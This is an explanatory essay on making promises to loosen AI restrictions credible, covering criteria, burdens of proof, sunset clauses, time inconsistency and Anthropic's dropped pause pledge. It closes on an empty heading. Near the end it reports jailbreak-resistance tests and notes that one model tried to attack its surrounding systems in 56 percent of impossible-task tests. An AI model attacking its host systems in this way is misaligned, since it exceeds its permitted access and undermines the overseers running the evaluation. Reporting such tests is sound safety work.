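# How to commit in advance to loosening AI restrictions: criteria, reviewers, deadlines, delegated thresholds and reciprocal pledges

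## What it means to promise that a restriction will be loosened

A restriction is a rule that limits the development, release or use of an AI system or capability. A company may withhold a model from the public and offer it only to customers it has checked. A legislature may attach extra duties to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and states may agree to cap the size of training runs. Those who impose restrictions seldom mean them to be permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals to limit AI development envisage an end, because a broad limit also gives up the technology's benefits, although some writers hold that nobody should ever build systems above a certain level of capability.

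Anyone who wants a restriction to end has to say when, which amounts to a promise to both the people it binds and the people it protects.

### The basic terms

A *relaxation condition* is a stated condition that, when met, loosens a restriction. Finke considers an international cap on the computation used to train a model. The cap rises when the condition is met, and he expects a series of such rises over the years. A *termination condition* is a relaxation condition that ends the restriction. For a cap, the difference between loosening and ending is a matter of degree, because raising the cap far enough has the same effect as abolishing it.

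The *default* is what happens if nobody decides anything. For example, the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a power to amend parts of the Act. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, most of that power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects at least three months before the period ends. A drafter could as easily have written the clause so that the power ended if neither body acted.

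The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce the evidence, and to lose if it falls short. *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which put it in a class with "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computer). The developer may contest this, but must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the risk is absent, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the developer's evidence is inconclusive, the model stays in the class, even though the Commission has not proved that the risk exists.

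A *credible commitment* is a promise that others expect the promisor to keep because breaking it later would harm the promisor or be impossible. Even a sincere promise may not be credible, because keeping it may no longer be the best thing to do when it falls due (economists call this time inconsistency). Finke describes a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the treaty he analyses, no state can switch off another's computers, and a state's main reason to comply is that a violation would damage its reputation. In the strong version, which he takes from other proposals, the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key.

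### The two halves of the promise

Promising to loosen a restriction means promising both to keep it until a condition holds and to loosen it once the condition does. People who talk about "conditional" restrictions often make only one of these promises.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but does not require lifting it once they are met, so a government that adopted the wording as law could keep the ban indefinitely without violating that law. The AI Act has a milder form of the same gap. Under Article 7, the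 Commission may take a system off the list of high-risk uses when the system no longer poses a significant risk and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection, but the article sets no date by which the Commission must do so.

The promisor can break its commitment to keep the restriction until the condition is met by lifting it early, or by announcing on weak evidence that the condition has been met. It can break its commitment to lift the restriction afterwards by keeping it anyway, which it can do quietly by never examining the evidence or by adding a further requirement when the old one is nearly met. Lifting the restriction too early puts the people it protected at risk, while lifting it too late harms developers and everyone who would have used the system.

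A mechanism that enforces one half of the promise may not enforce the other. The shared keys in Finke's strong version make it very hard for a signatory to resume development too soon, but they would also let a single signatory keep everyone stopped after the condition was met.

### An example: vetted access to a vulnerability-finding model

Suppose a model is very good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break in. A rule allows its developer to offer it only to vetted defenders until common software is better protected. After that, anyone may use it.

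*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how developers might favour defenders when distributing cyber capabilities, describes a similar scenario in which a developer gives vetted security researchers and open-source programmers early access to an agent that finds vulnerabilities, before any broader release. The study orders access policies from most to least restrictive: Deny by Default, where a select few defenders get the model; Manage Access; and Promote Access, where the developer spreads the capability widely. Loosening the rule in the example means moving towards Promote Access.

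OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, already does this kind of vetting through a scheme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the scheme's controls: identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. The announcement also indicates how much a restriction can withhold. On OpenAI's internal set of advanced cybersecurity requests, a specialised model open only to the upper tier of approved users completed 95.0 percent, while the company's general model with its ordinary safeguards completed 1.5 percent. Most of the gap comes from refusals, because the test measures how often a model complies with a request.

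Now put values on the choice. Lifting the rule is worth 10 units to society. If defences prove inadequate, lifting costs 200. These numbers are invented, and they have no purpose beyond keeping the arithmetic easy to follow. Write *p* for the chance that defences are inadequate. The 10 units arrive in either case, so the expected value of lifting is

10 − 200*p*,

against zero for leaving the rule in place. Lifting therefore pays only when *p* is below 10/200, which is 5 percent. At 2 percent society gains 6 units on average from lifting; at 10 percent it loses 10.

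The threshold is this low because wrongly lifting the rule does much more harm than wrongly keeping it. Lifting it when defences are inadequate leaves society 190 units worse off (the 200 lost, less the 10 gained), while keeping it when they are adequate forgoes 10. The second half of the promise still matters. A regulator that lifts the rule at a 20 percent chance of inadequacy causes an expected loss of 30 units, and one that keeps it at 1 percent forgoes an expected gain of 8. The threshold also does not settle what *p* is. Two competent people may read the same evidence and estimate *p* at 3 percent and 8 percent, in which case only the first should lift the rule.

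The nearest real counterpart began on 7 April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic would not release the model generally, but gave access to its launch partners and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its stated eventual goal was for its users to deploy models of this class safely and at scale, which required better safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs. The condition therefore concerned the model's own safeguards, whereas the condition in the invented example concerns the state of the world's software. Anthropic gave no date and no measure of how good the safeguards had to be, and it named no outside judge.

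Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations and repeated that general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had judged all existing safeguards insufficient less than three months earlier. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reported the company's explanation that it had been improving the safeguards for months and that they were now "robust enough for a general release". That may well be true, but neither Glasswing announcement gave a criterion for judging whether safeguards were robust enough, so an outsider reading them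 could not tell whether the safeguards had met the original standard or Anthropic had lowered it.

The June release relaxed the restriction but did not end it. Fable 5 came with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, stayed limited to a small group of vetted partners. The US government suspended the June models and then allowed them back. Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later model in the series that is still available only to vetted organisations.

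OpenAI attached a similarly open condition to its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first and that wider defensive access would follow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", which left OpenAI to decide when the condition was met.

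### Why anyone wants the promise in advance

A government could restrict an AI model today without saying when or how the restriction will end, which would leave it free to decide later with whatever it had learned by then. The case for giving up some of this freedom by making a promise depends on what other people do in the meantime.

Developers and their suppliers invest according to the rules they expect. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, about *if-then commitments*, which are pledges to have certain protective measures in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay development or release if they are not. A developer that has made such a pledge and expects the capability in a given number of years can work backwards to the staff and security it will need. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement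 that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. This is a company's account of itself, but the mechanism is plausible. It also applies to loosening, because a pledge not to deploy a model until the measures are in place already states the condition for lifting the restriction.

In the vetted-access example, the developer gains a commercial reason to pay for repairs to common software if it believes that those repairs will end the rule. Developers may also pay without such a promise, as Anthropic did when it put up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations into Project Glasswing. Expecting a restriction to end can also lead developers to spend money on things the promisor did not want. Finke points out that developers who are sure an agreement will lapse on a known date could spend the interval preparing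 a larger development effort for the day after.

The public, too, may accept a restriction more easily if it can end. This is a reasonable claim, but the evidence for it here is thin. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the company's plan to open up models of this class eventually. He said the arrangement was bad news for anyone outside the circle of partners, but he could live with it because extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". He also thought the danger was real, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of an ending influenced him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling from the organisers of the superintelligence statement, in which 64 percent agreed with the conditional prohibition and 5 percent supported the status quo. Testing the claim properly would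 have required asking a comparable group about a permanent ban.

Rival states want to know what they are agreeing to when they accept a cap on training, because they give up something they value and their view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than their view of most other subjects. Finke infers that states will prefer agreements with a plausible way out, and he reports that some people see the lack of consensus on how a limit would end as an obstacle to having one. He reviewed agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave before then.

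Companies face the same question over a shorter period. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. A competitor deciding whether to match Anthropic's restrictions on such a model would want to know whether they would last a few months or several years. Defenders still waiting for access would want to know too. Anthropic had admitted roughly 200 organisations by then, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

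### The devices

Several devices can make one or both halves of the promise believable. The table shows the usual form of each, applied to the vetted-access rule, but a drafter can change any cell. In practice, drafters combine them. Article 51 of the AI Act, for instance, combines a presumption that the developer must rebut with a threshold that the Commission must amend when technical progress makes this necessary.

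| Device | What triggers relaxation | Who decides | Default if nobody acts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria written in advance | Software defences reach a published level | The body that imposed the rule | The rule stays | The developer proves that defences have reached the level |
| Assigned burden of proof | The evidence meets, or fails to meet, a set standard | The body that imposed the rule | The side with the burden loses | Either the developer proves that lifting is safe, or the regulator proves that the rule is still needed |
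| Independent reviewer | The reviewer finds defences adequate | A body separate from both regulator and developer | The rule stays until the reviewer reports | The developer makes the case for adequacy and the reviewer tests it |
| Expiry date (sunset clause) | The date arrives | Nobody, unless someone proposes renewal | The rule lapses | Supporters of the rule prove that it is still needed |
| Scheduled review | The review ends in a decision to loosen | The body that imposed the rule | The rule stays | Whoever wants a change proves the case for it |
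| Delegated threshold | An agency raises the capability level at which the rule begins to apply | The agency, subject to objection by the legislature | The old threshold stays | The agency shows that the old threshold is out of date |
| Reciprocal commitment | Other companies or states take the matching step | Each party, or a joint body | Each party's rule stays | Each party proves its own compliance to the others |
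| Staged loosening with power to reimpose | A stage passes without the agreed warning signs | The body that imposed the rule | The current stage continues | The developer proves readiness for the next stage; the regulator proves grounds for going back |

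## Why promises to loosen or to hold are doubted

In the vetted-access example, the software suppliers who would pay for repairs have to judge whether the regulator will keep its word.

### Time inconsistency

Fischer (1988) recalls that until 1977 discretion seemed at least as good as any rule for monetary policy, because a government that liked the rule's result could choose it without being bound. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, identified a problem missing from this argument. According to the background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004), the problem affects many policy decisions.

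One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, its best choice is to put up dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for flood defences it wanted to avoid. With patents, the government is tempted to withhold protection instead. Before an invention exists, it wants to promise the inventor a period of monopoly, but afterwards the efficient policy is to let everyone copy the invention. Inventors who expected to lose their protection would have less reason to invent.

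A regulator that promises to hold a restriction until defences are adequate faces the same problem as the flood-plain government. Companies may build products and sign up customers in the expectation of an early release, and holding firm would then disrupt all of them. If the regulator instead promises to loosen in return for safety work, its problem is like that of a government that promises patents, because it already has the benefit of the work by the time it must loosen.

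Kydland and Prescott set this out for two periods. The policymaker chooses π₁ and then π₂, private parties choose x₁ and then x₂, and S measures how well society does. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the policy they expect in the second period. When that period arrives, x₁ is already fixed, and a policymaker with discretion picks the π₂ that is best given x₁. A plan made at the outset would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, which adds this term to the condition for the best choice:

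(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how much the expected later policy changes the early private decision. The term in brackets measures how much that decision matters to society, both directly and through later private decisions. If either factor is zero, discretion does no harm. In the vetted-access example, x₁ is the suppliers' spending on repairs and π₂ is the decision about lifting the rule, so neither factor is likely to be zero.

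Kydland and Prescott say that policymakers should follow rules because discretion means choosing whatever is best in the current situation, not because policymakers are "stupid or evil."

### Two regulators whom suppliers cannot rely on

In the vetted-access example, lifting the rule is worth 10 to society but does 200 of harm if defences prove inadequate. Suppose suppliers can spend 3 on repairs, which cuts the chance of inadequacy from 20 percent to 2 percent. Suppliers gain 5 if the regulator lifts the rule, and that 5 is part of society's 10. These numbers are invented too.

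An unbiased regulator does not need to bind itself in this case. Lifting the restriction is worth 10 − 40 = −30 without the repairs and 10 − 4 = 6 with them, so the regulator lifts it only after the repairs. Suppliers expect this, so they spend 3 on the repairs to gain 5.

A regulator who fears blame may count harm three times. It then values lifting the restriction at 10 − 12 = −2 even after the repairs, and refuses. A regulator under commercial pressure may count only a fifth of the harm. It then values lifting the restriction without any repairs at 10 − 8 = 2, and goes ahead. Suppliers have no reason to invest in repairs in either case, because the repairs would not change the decision.

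| Regulator | Weight on harm | Lifting without repairs, as the regulator sees it | Lifting after repairs, as the regulator sees it | What suppliers do | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | −30 | 6 | Invest | 3 |
| Fears blame | 3 | −110 | −2 | Do not invest; the rule stays | 0 |
| Under commercial pressure | 1/5 | 2 | 9.2 | Do not invest; the rule goes | −30 |

A binding rule that lifts the restriction once suppliers make the repairs, and not before, gives them a profit of 2 and leaves society 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 better off than keeping the restriction without repairs. With these numbers, discretion works equally well for any regulator who counts harm at between a quarter and two and a half times its true size, so the case for binding depends on the regulator's bias being fairly large.

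A regulator's promise to loosen a restriction can fail if suppliers doubt that it would keep the restriction in place without the repairs. Suppliers do not have to be certain that the regulator will keep its promise. They will invest if the repairs raise the chance that the restriction is lifted by more than 60 percentage points. Suppose they put that chance at 90 percent with the repairs and 40 percent without them. The difference is only 50 points, so they will not pay for the repairs, even though they think the regulator will very probably reward the work.

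The two biased regulators also differ in whether they would accept the binding rule. Counting the suppliers' 3, the regulator under commercial pressure would get 10 − 0.8 − 3 = 6.2 from the rule by its own weights, against 2 without it, so it would gain by binding itself, as Kydland and Prescott's policymakers would. The regulator that fears blame would get −5 with the rule and 0 without it, so somebody else, such as a legislature, would have to impose it. The exception is a regulator that also values the repairs for their own sake, perhaps because they stop other attackers. It might sincerely promise to lift the restriction in order to get the repairs, and then not want to keep the promise.

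### Where the biases come from

If an attacker uses a newly released model to shut down a hospital, reporters can name the official who allowed the release. If the official had withheld the model, some flaws that defenders would have found with it might have gone unfixed, but nobody could say which attacks resulted. Officials who care about their careers will therefore tend to keep restrictions in place too long.

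Some companies that have access under a restriction will encourage regulators to keep the restriction in place. A security firm with vetted access can offer services that excluded competitors cannot match, and it loses this advantage when access opens. It also knows a great deal about the state of software defences, so a regulator may well ask its opinion.

Goals change as well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes a "type shift" problem, in which evidence of today's intentions may be a poor guide to later ones because the people in charge are replaced and those who stay change their aims. The same problem applies to a regulator whose promise falls due in five years. Before an election, a minister may want the good news of a release or may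 want to put off one that could go wrong.

Competition and revenue push towards loosening. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. That policy called for a pause if a model crossed certain capability thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He was defending a change he had led, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, but the admission is also uncomfortable for his employer. The other biases in this list rest on reasoning about incentives.

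### Do emergency measures persist?

The best-known argument that governments keep powers they have gained is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. He argued that the US government expands in each emergency and afterwards retreats only part of the way, like a ratchet. In his account, people come to see the new powers as normal, and those who benefit from the powers defend them.

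Some measures adopted in a crisis have lasted for decades. Congress introduced the modern system of withholding income tax from wages in 1943, during the Second World War, and employers still withhold it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades.

Critics of the thesis can point to emergency measures that governments largely reversed. US federal spending fell from about 41 percent of national output in 1945 to about 11 percent in 1948, close to the 1940 level of just under 10 percent. Washington also dropped most wartime price controls within about two years of the war's end, and governments that imposed lockdowns in 2020 later lifted them. The small increase in spending that remained, which defenders of the thesis may cite, might have happened without the war, and there is no peacetime 1940s to compare.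 The evidence may also be skewed, because the emergency powers that people remember are often the ones that survived.

The thesis therefore seems too strong as a general rule. In these few cases, the measures that ended quickly heavily burdened nearly everyone, while those that lasted either raised money or burdened a narrower group. If that pattern holds more widely, a vetted-access rule will probably last, because it places little burden on the vetted companies, and most of the many people who would gain from its end are unaware of it.

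### Remedies and their prices

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. Patell and Guest give a longer list of devices. They write about relations between states, and the stakes they consider are far higher than in most AI regulation, but the logic of each device applies to both.

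The easiest way to make a promise credible is to stake a reputation on it. A regulator promises in public, so that it loses the trust of voters, companies or other states if it breaks the promise. Patell and Guest, following earlier work, call this *tying hands*, because the promisor is penalised only if it breaks its word. They cite a survey experiment that found that such penalties can make assurances credible. But the audience has to notice and care. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and few voters anywhere would punish an agency for keeping a technical restriction a year too long. The gain from breaking the promise can also grow, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. It affects companies too, since a pledge made when a model is worth little may become very expensive to keep when its successor is worth a great deal.

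Spending money is a weak way for an agency to show good faith. Building a testing laboratory shows that the agency will be able to check the condition, but not that it will keep its promise, because the laboratory costs the same either way. In Patell and Guest's setting, a state that planned to break its word would willingly pay such costs to avoid suspicion.

A posted penalty changes the later choice if it is large enough. In the investment example, the regulator who fears blame sees a loss of 2 from lifting the restriction after the repairs, so a penalty of more than 2 for refusing would change its decision. The regulator under commercial pressure sees a gain of 2 from lifting early, so a penalty of more than 2 for doing so would stop it. Patell and Guest consider an escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets and returns them only if the promisor keeps its word. A deposit large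 enough to deter a breach may be politically impossible. The promisor can also wait until it recovers its assets and break the promise the next day. One of Patell and Guest's answers is to keep AI chips indefinitely in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them, while the owner continues to use them remotely.

A government can instead delegate the decision to someone with a different or weaker bias. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that a government can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But delegating means losing control, and the delegate may develop new biases. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, but they warn that outsiders may not be able to see the officials' commitment to restraint and may doubt that it would survive a very different situation.

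Changing the legal default can let a restriction end without further action. If the vetted-access rule lapses once suppliers show that they have made the repairs, a regulator who fears blame does not have to sign anything, and keeping the rule requires a visible act. But the default takes effect on schedule even if something has gone wrong in the meantime. The legislature can also rewrite the default, and a procedure that slows this down also slows the correction of mistakes.

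The strongest way to make a promise credible is to remove the means of reversing it, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) has lifted the restriction permanently, because nobody can recall the copies. A promise to hold could rely on hardware that prevents AI systems from having a given capability, though its proponents thought the technology might need several more years. Outsiders would have to verify that the known systems lack the capability and that no secret systems exist. A system without the capability might also help to build a successor that has it. Even if these problems were solved, whoever made the promise would no longer be able to correct an error.

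Patell and Guest think that probably no single near-term measure would be enough, but that several together might be. They add that an audience is easier to convince if it is unsure of the promisor's intentions than if it already believes they are bad. The suppliers are a small-scale example, since a device only has to move their expectations past the 60-point mark.

### The objection from uncertainty

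All these remedies assume that the promisor knows what to commit to. Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword" because they make it harder to do the wrong thing later if whoever wrote them predicted the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if not. He thinks good commitments about AI are harder to write than he once believed.

The investment example shows how much this objection can matter. Suppose there is a chance *r* that the repairs do not work, perhaps because attackers find a new technique, and that the risk stays at 20 percent. A rigid rule requires lifting the restriction anyway. Society then gets 3 if the repairs work and 10 − 40 − 3 = −33 if they fail. The expected value is 3 − 36*r*, so if *r* exceeds about 8 percent, society would do better with the regulator who fears blame and never lifts the restriction.

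The usual reply is that a rule can contain exceptions. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as the plan fixes them beforehand. Suppose the vetted-access rule has an escape clause that keeps the restriction in place if the repairs fail. If they do fail, society loses only the 3 that suppliers spent, so the expected value becomes 3 − 6*r*. Suppliers now receive their 5 only if the repairs work, so they invest as long as *r* is below 40 percent. At *r* = 10 percent, the expected value is 2.4 with the clause and −0.6 without it.

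This is a good reply if somebody reliable can tell whether the repairs have failed. If the regulator that fears blame judges this alone, it can invoke the clause every time, and suppliers have no more reason to trust the promise than before.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The main AI case is a promise to hold. Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. The company committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to meet the safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote in response to a British government initiative, calls this pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

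A footnote in the 2023 text also set conditions for loosening. A model that at first needed ASL-3 safeguards might later drop to ASL-2 if biological or cyber defences improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. Anthropic excluded the effects of other companies' language models, so that developers could not justify weaker safeguards by pointing to one another. The footnote did not specify how much defences had to improve.

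The pledge had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. But the prominent wording stayed firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the phrase.

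Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of what others do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from recommendations for the whole industry that the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Some further commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still keeps the industry recommendations separate.

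Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It also said that the political climate was anti-regulatory and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the higher levels. It quoted the research organisation RAND's judgement that meeting one such security standard is "currently not possible".

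Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very much like the old policy. The investment example predicts this effect when people believe a condition and can meet it. But for the next levels, he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements in time without a pause that might last years, and the urgency disappeared.

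Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used its exception when needed. In a 2023 introduction to such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, the evaluation organisation METR proposed an escape clause and said that a company invoking it should say openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky doubts that this would have caused much alarm while the evidence was so unclear. He feared that it would instead teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient.

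Critics think Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave people reason to doubt such promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI developers as worthless. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to a mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, but he accepts that it was easy to think otherwise and that Anthropic is responsible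 for this.

Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an open change of policy to a promise the company would not have kept. But they still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

The policy texts are not enough to determine whether Anthropic learned that the pledge was a mistake or gave way as the prospect of having to pause came closer. Either explanation would lead to the same rewrite at about the same time, since the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The pledge rested mainly on Anthropic's reputation, and an outsider in 2023 had little else by which to judge whether the company would really pause. Anthropic wrote the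 condition for pausing, judged whether its models met it and could amend the text.

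## Criteria written in advance

Anthropic's pause pledge depended on capability thresholds that proved ambiguous once its models came near them. People writing a restriction can reduce this ambiguity by deciding at the start what will count as meeting the condition. They can't eliminate it, because they are writing about technology that does not exist yet.

### The parts of a criterion

A relaxation criterion has five parts: what quantity is measured, what threshold it must reach, who measures it, how long the result must hold, and whether meeting the criterion requires relaxation or only permits it.

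Here is a bad criterion for ending the rule in the vetted-access example:

> The regulator may end the restriction when suppliers have fixed 90 percent of the vulnerabilities reported to them.

Despite its precise-looking number, this criterion measures how quickly suppliers deal with reports rather than the danger, which comes from the flaws that remain. The developer could reach 90 percent by reporting many trivial flaws and holding back the difficult ones. Suppliers could publish fixes that half their customers never install. The criterion names no one to do the counting, so the figures would probably come from the developer and the suppliers, who both gain from a release. The share might also reach 90 percent for only an afternoon and still meet the criterion. Because the regulator "may" act but does not have to, it could keep the restriction for fear of blame, whatever the figures were.

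A better criterion takes longer to write:

> Every three months, a laboratory that the regulator appoints and pays draws 50 programs at random from a published list of 5,000 in wide use. It runs the restricted model for a fixed amount of computing time against the version of each program that most organisations have installed. If the model produces working attacks on no more than 2 of the 50 programs in each of two consecutive tests, the regulator must open access within 30 days.

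This comes much closer to measuring what an attacker could do with the model to software in use, which is the real worry. Random sampling makes it hard for suppliers to prepare only the programs the laboratory will test.

Requiring a second test makes it less likely that a model passes by luck. Suppose the model could break into 10 percent of the listed programs, which is too many. It would still pass a single test, by breaking into 2 or fewer of 50 sampled programs, about 11 percent of the time, but it would pass two separate tests only about 1.2 percent of the time. The second test also delays some deserved releases. If the model could break into an acceptable 2 percent of the programs, it would pass one test 92 percent of the time and two in a row 85 percent of the time.

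An official who began by thinking these two cases equally likely would, after one pass, put the chance that defences are inadequate at

0.112 / (0.112 + 0.922) ≈ 11 percent.

After two passes the chance falls to about 1.4 percent. With the payoffs used earlier, lifting the rule is worthwhile only if that chance is below 5 percent, so this official should wait for the second test.

The better criterion can still go wrong. The list may leave out the software that runs a hospital's equipment, and an attacker may spend far more computing time than the laboratory did. The word "must" makes such mistakes more harmful, because it requires the regulator to open access even after noticing them. An exception for evidence of such mistakes would help, as long as someone other than a regulator who fears blame decides when it applies.

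### If-then commitments and the step they leave out

AI developers already had written criteria of a kind in 2024, when Karnofsky published his primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced they would produce something similar.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The capability that triggers the commitment is called a *tripwire*. In this example, a model reaches it if it can advise a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely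 to obtain its weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

Nobody can test for the tripwire directly, because that would involve making and releasing weapons. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were simple sets of questions that were easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but the developer learns much less from a pass. Anthropic had this problem when its models passed most of its quick biology tests. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests show that the capability is near. He also suggests using a *red team*, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards and certifies them only if it can't.

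The commitment has this logical form:

if the model has capability X, then release requires safeguards Y.

A developer that releases the model without safeguards Y breaks the commitment. But the commitment makes those safeguards necessary for release, not sufficient, so, like the superintelligence statement, it contains a promise to hold a restriction and no promise to loosen it.

A company seldom needs to promise that it will release its own profitable model, so leaving out that promise did little harm in company policies. The omission matters more if a regulator or a treaty copies the form of those policies. A developer could then spend years building every safeguard on the list and still be refused, without the regulator breaking any commitment.

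There is a good reason not to make such conditions sufficient for release. Karnofsky warned that risks nobody has thought of may prove more important than those on the list, and a sufficient condition would oblige the regulator to allow release despite them. He also wrote that it was still an open question how to determine whether safeguards are sufficient. Finke, who wants conditions that states could put in a treaty, still urges companies to turn their necessary conditions for releasing current models into sufficient ones. As a compromise, the listed safeguards could count as sufficient unless, by a fixed date, the regulator publishes evidence of a serious danger they do not cover.

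OpenAI acted on an if-then commitment in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, so it slowed development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

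On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would try to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. These results are useful, but the announcement gave no pass mark for either test, so a reader cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 80 percent would have stopped the release.

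### Finke's tests for a condition

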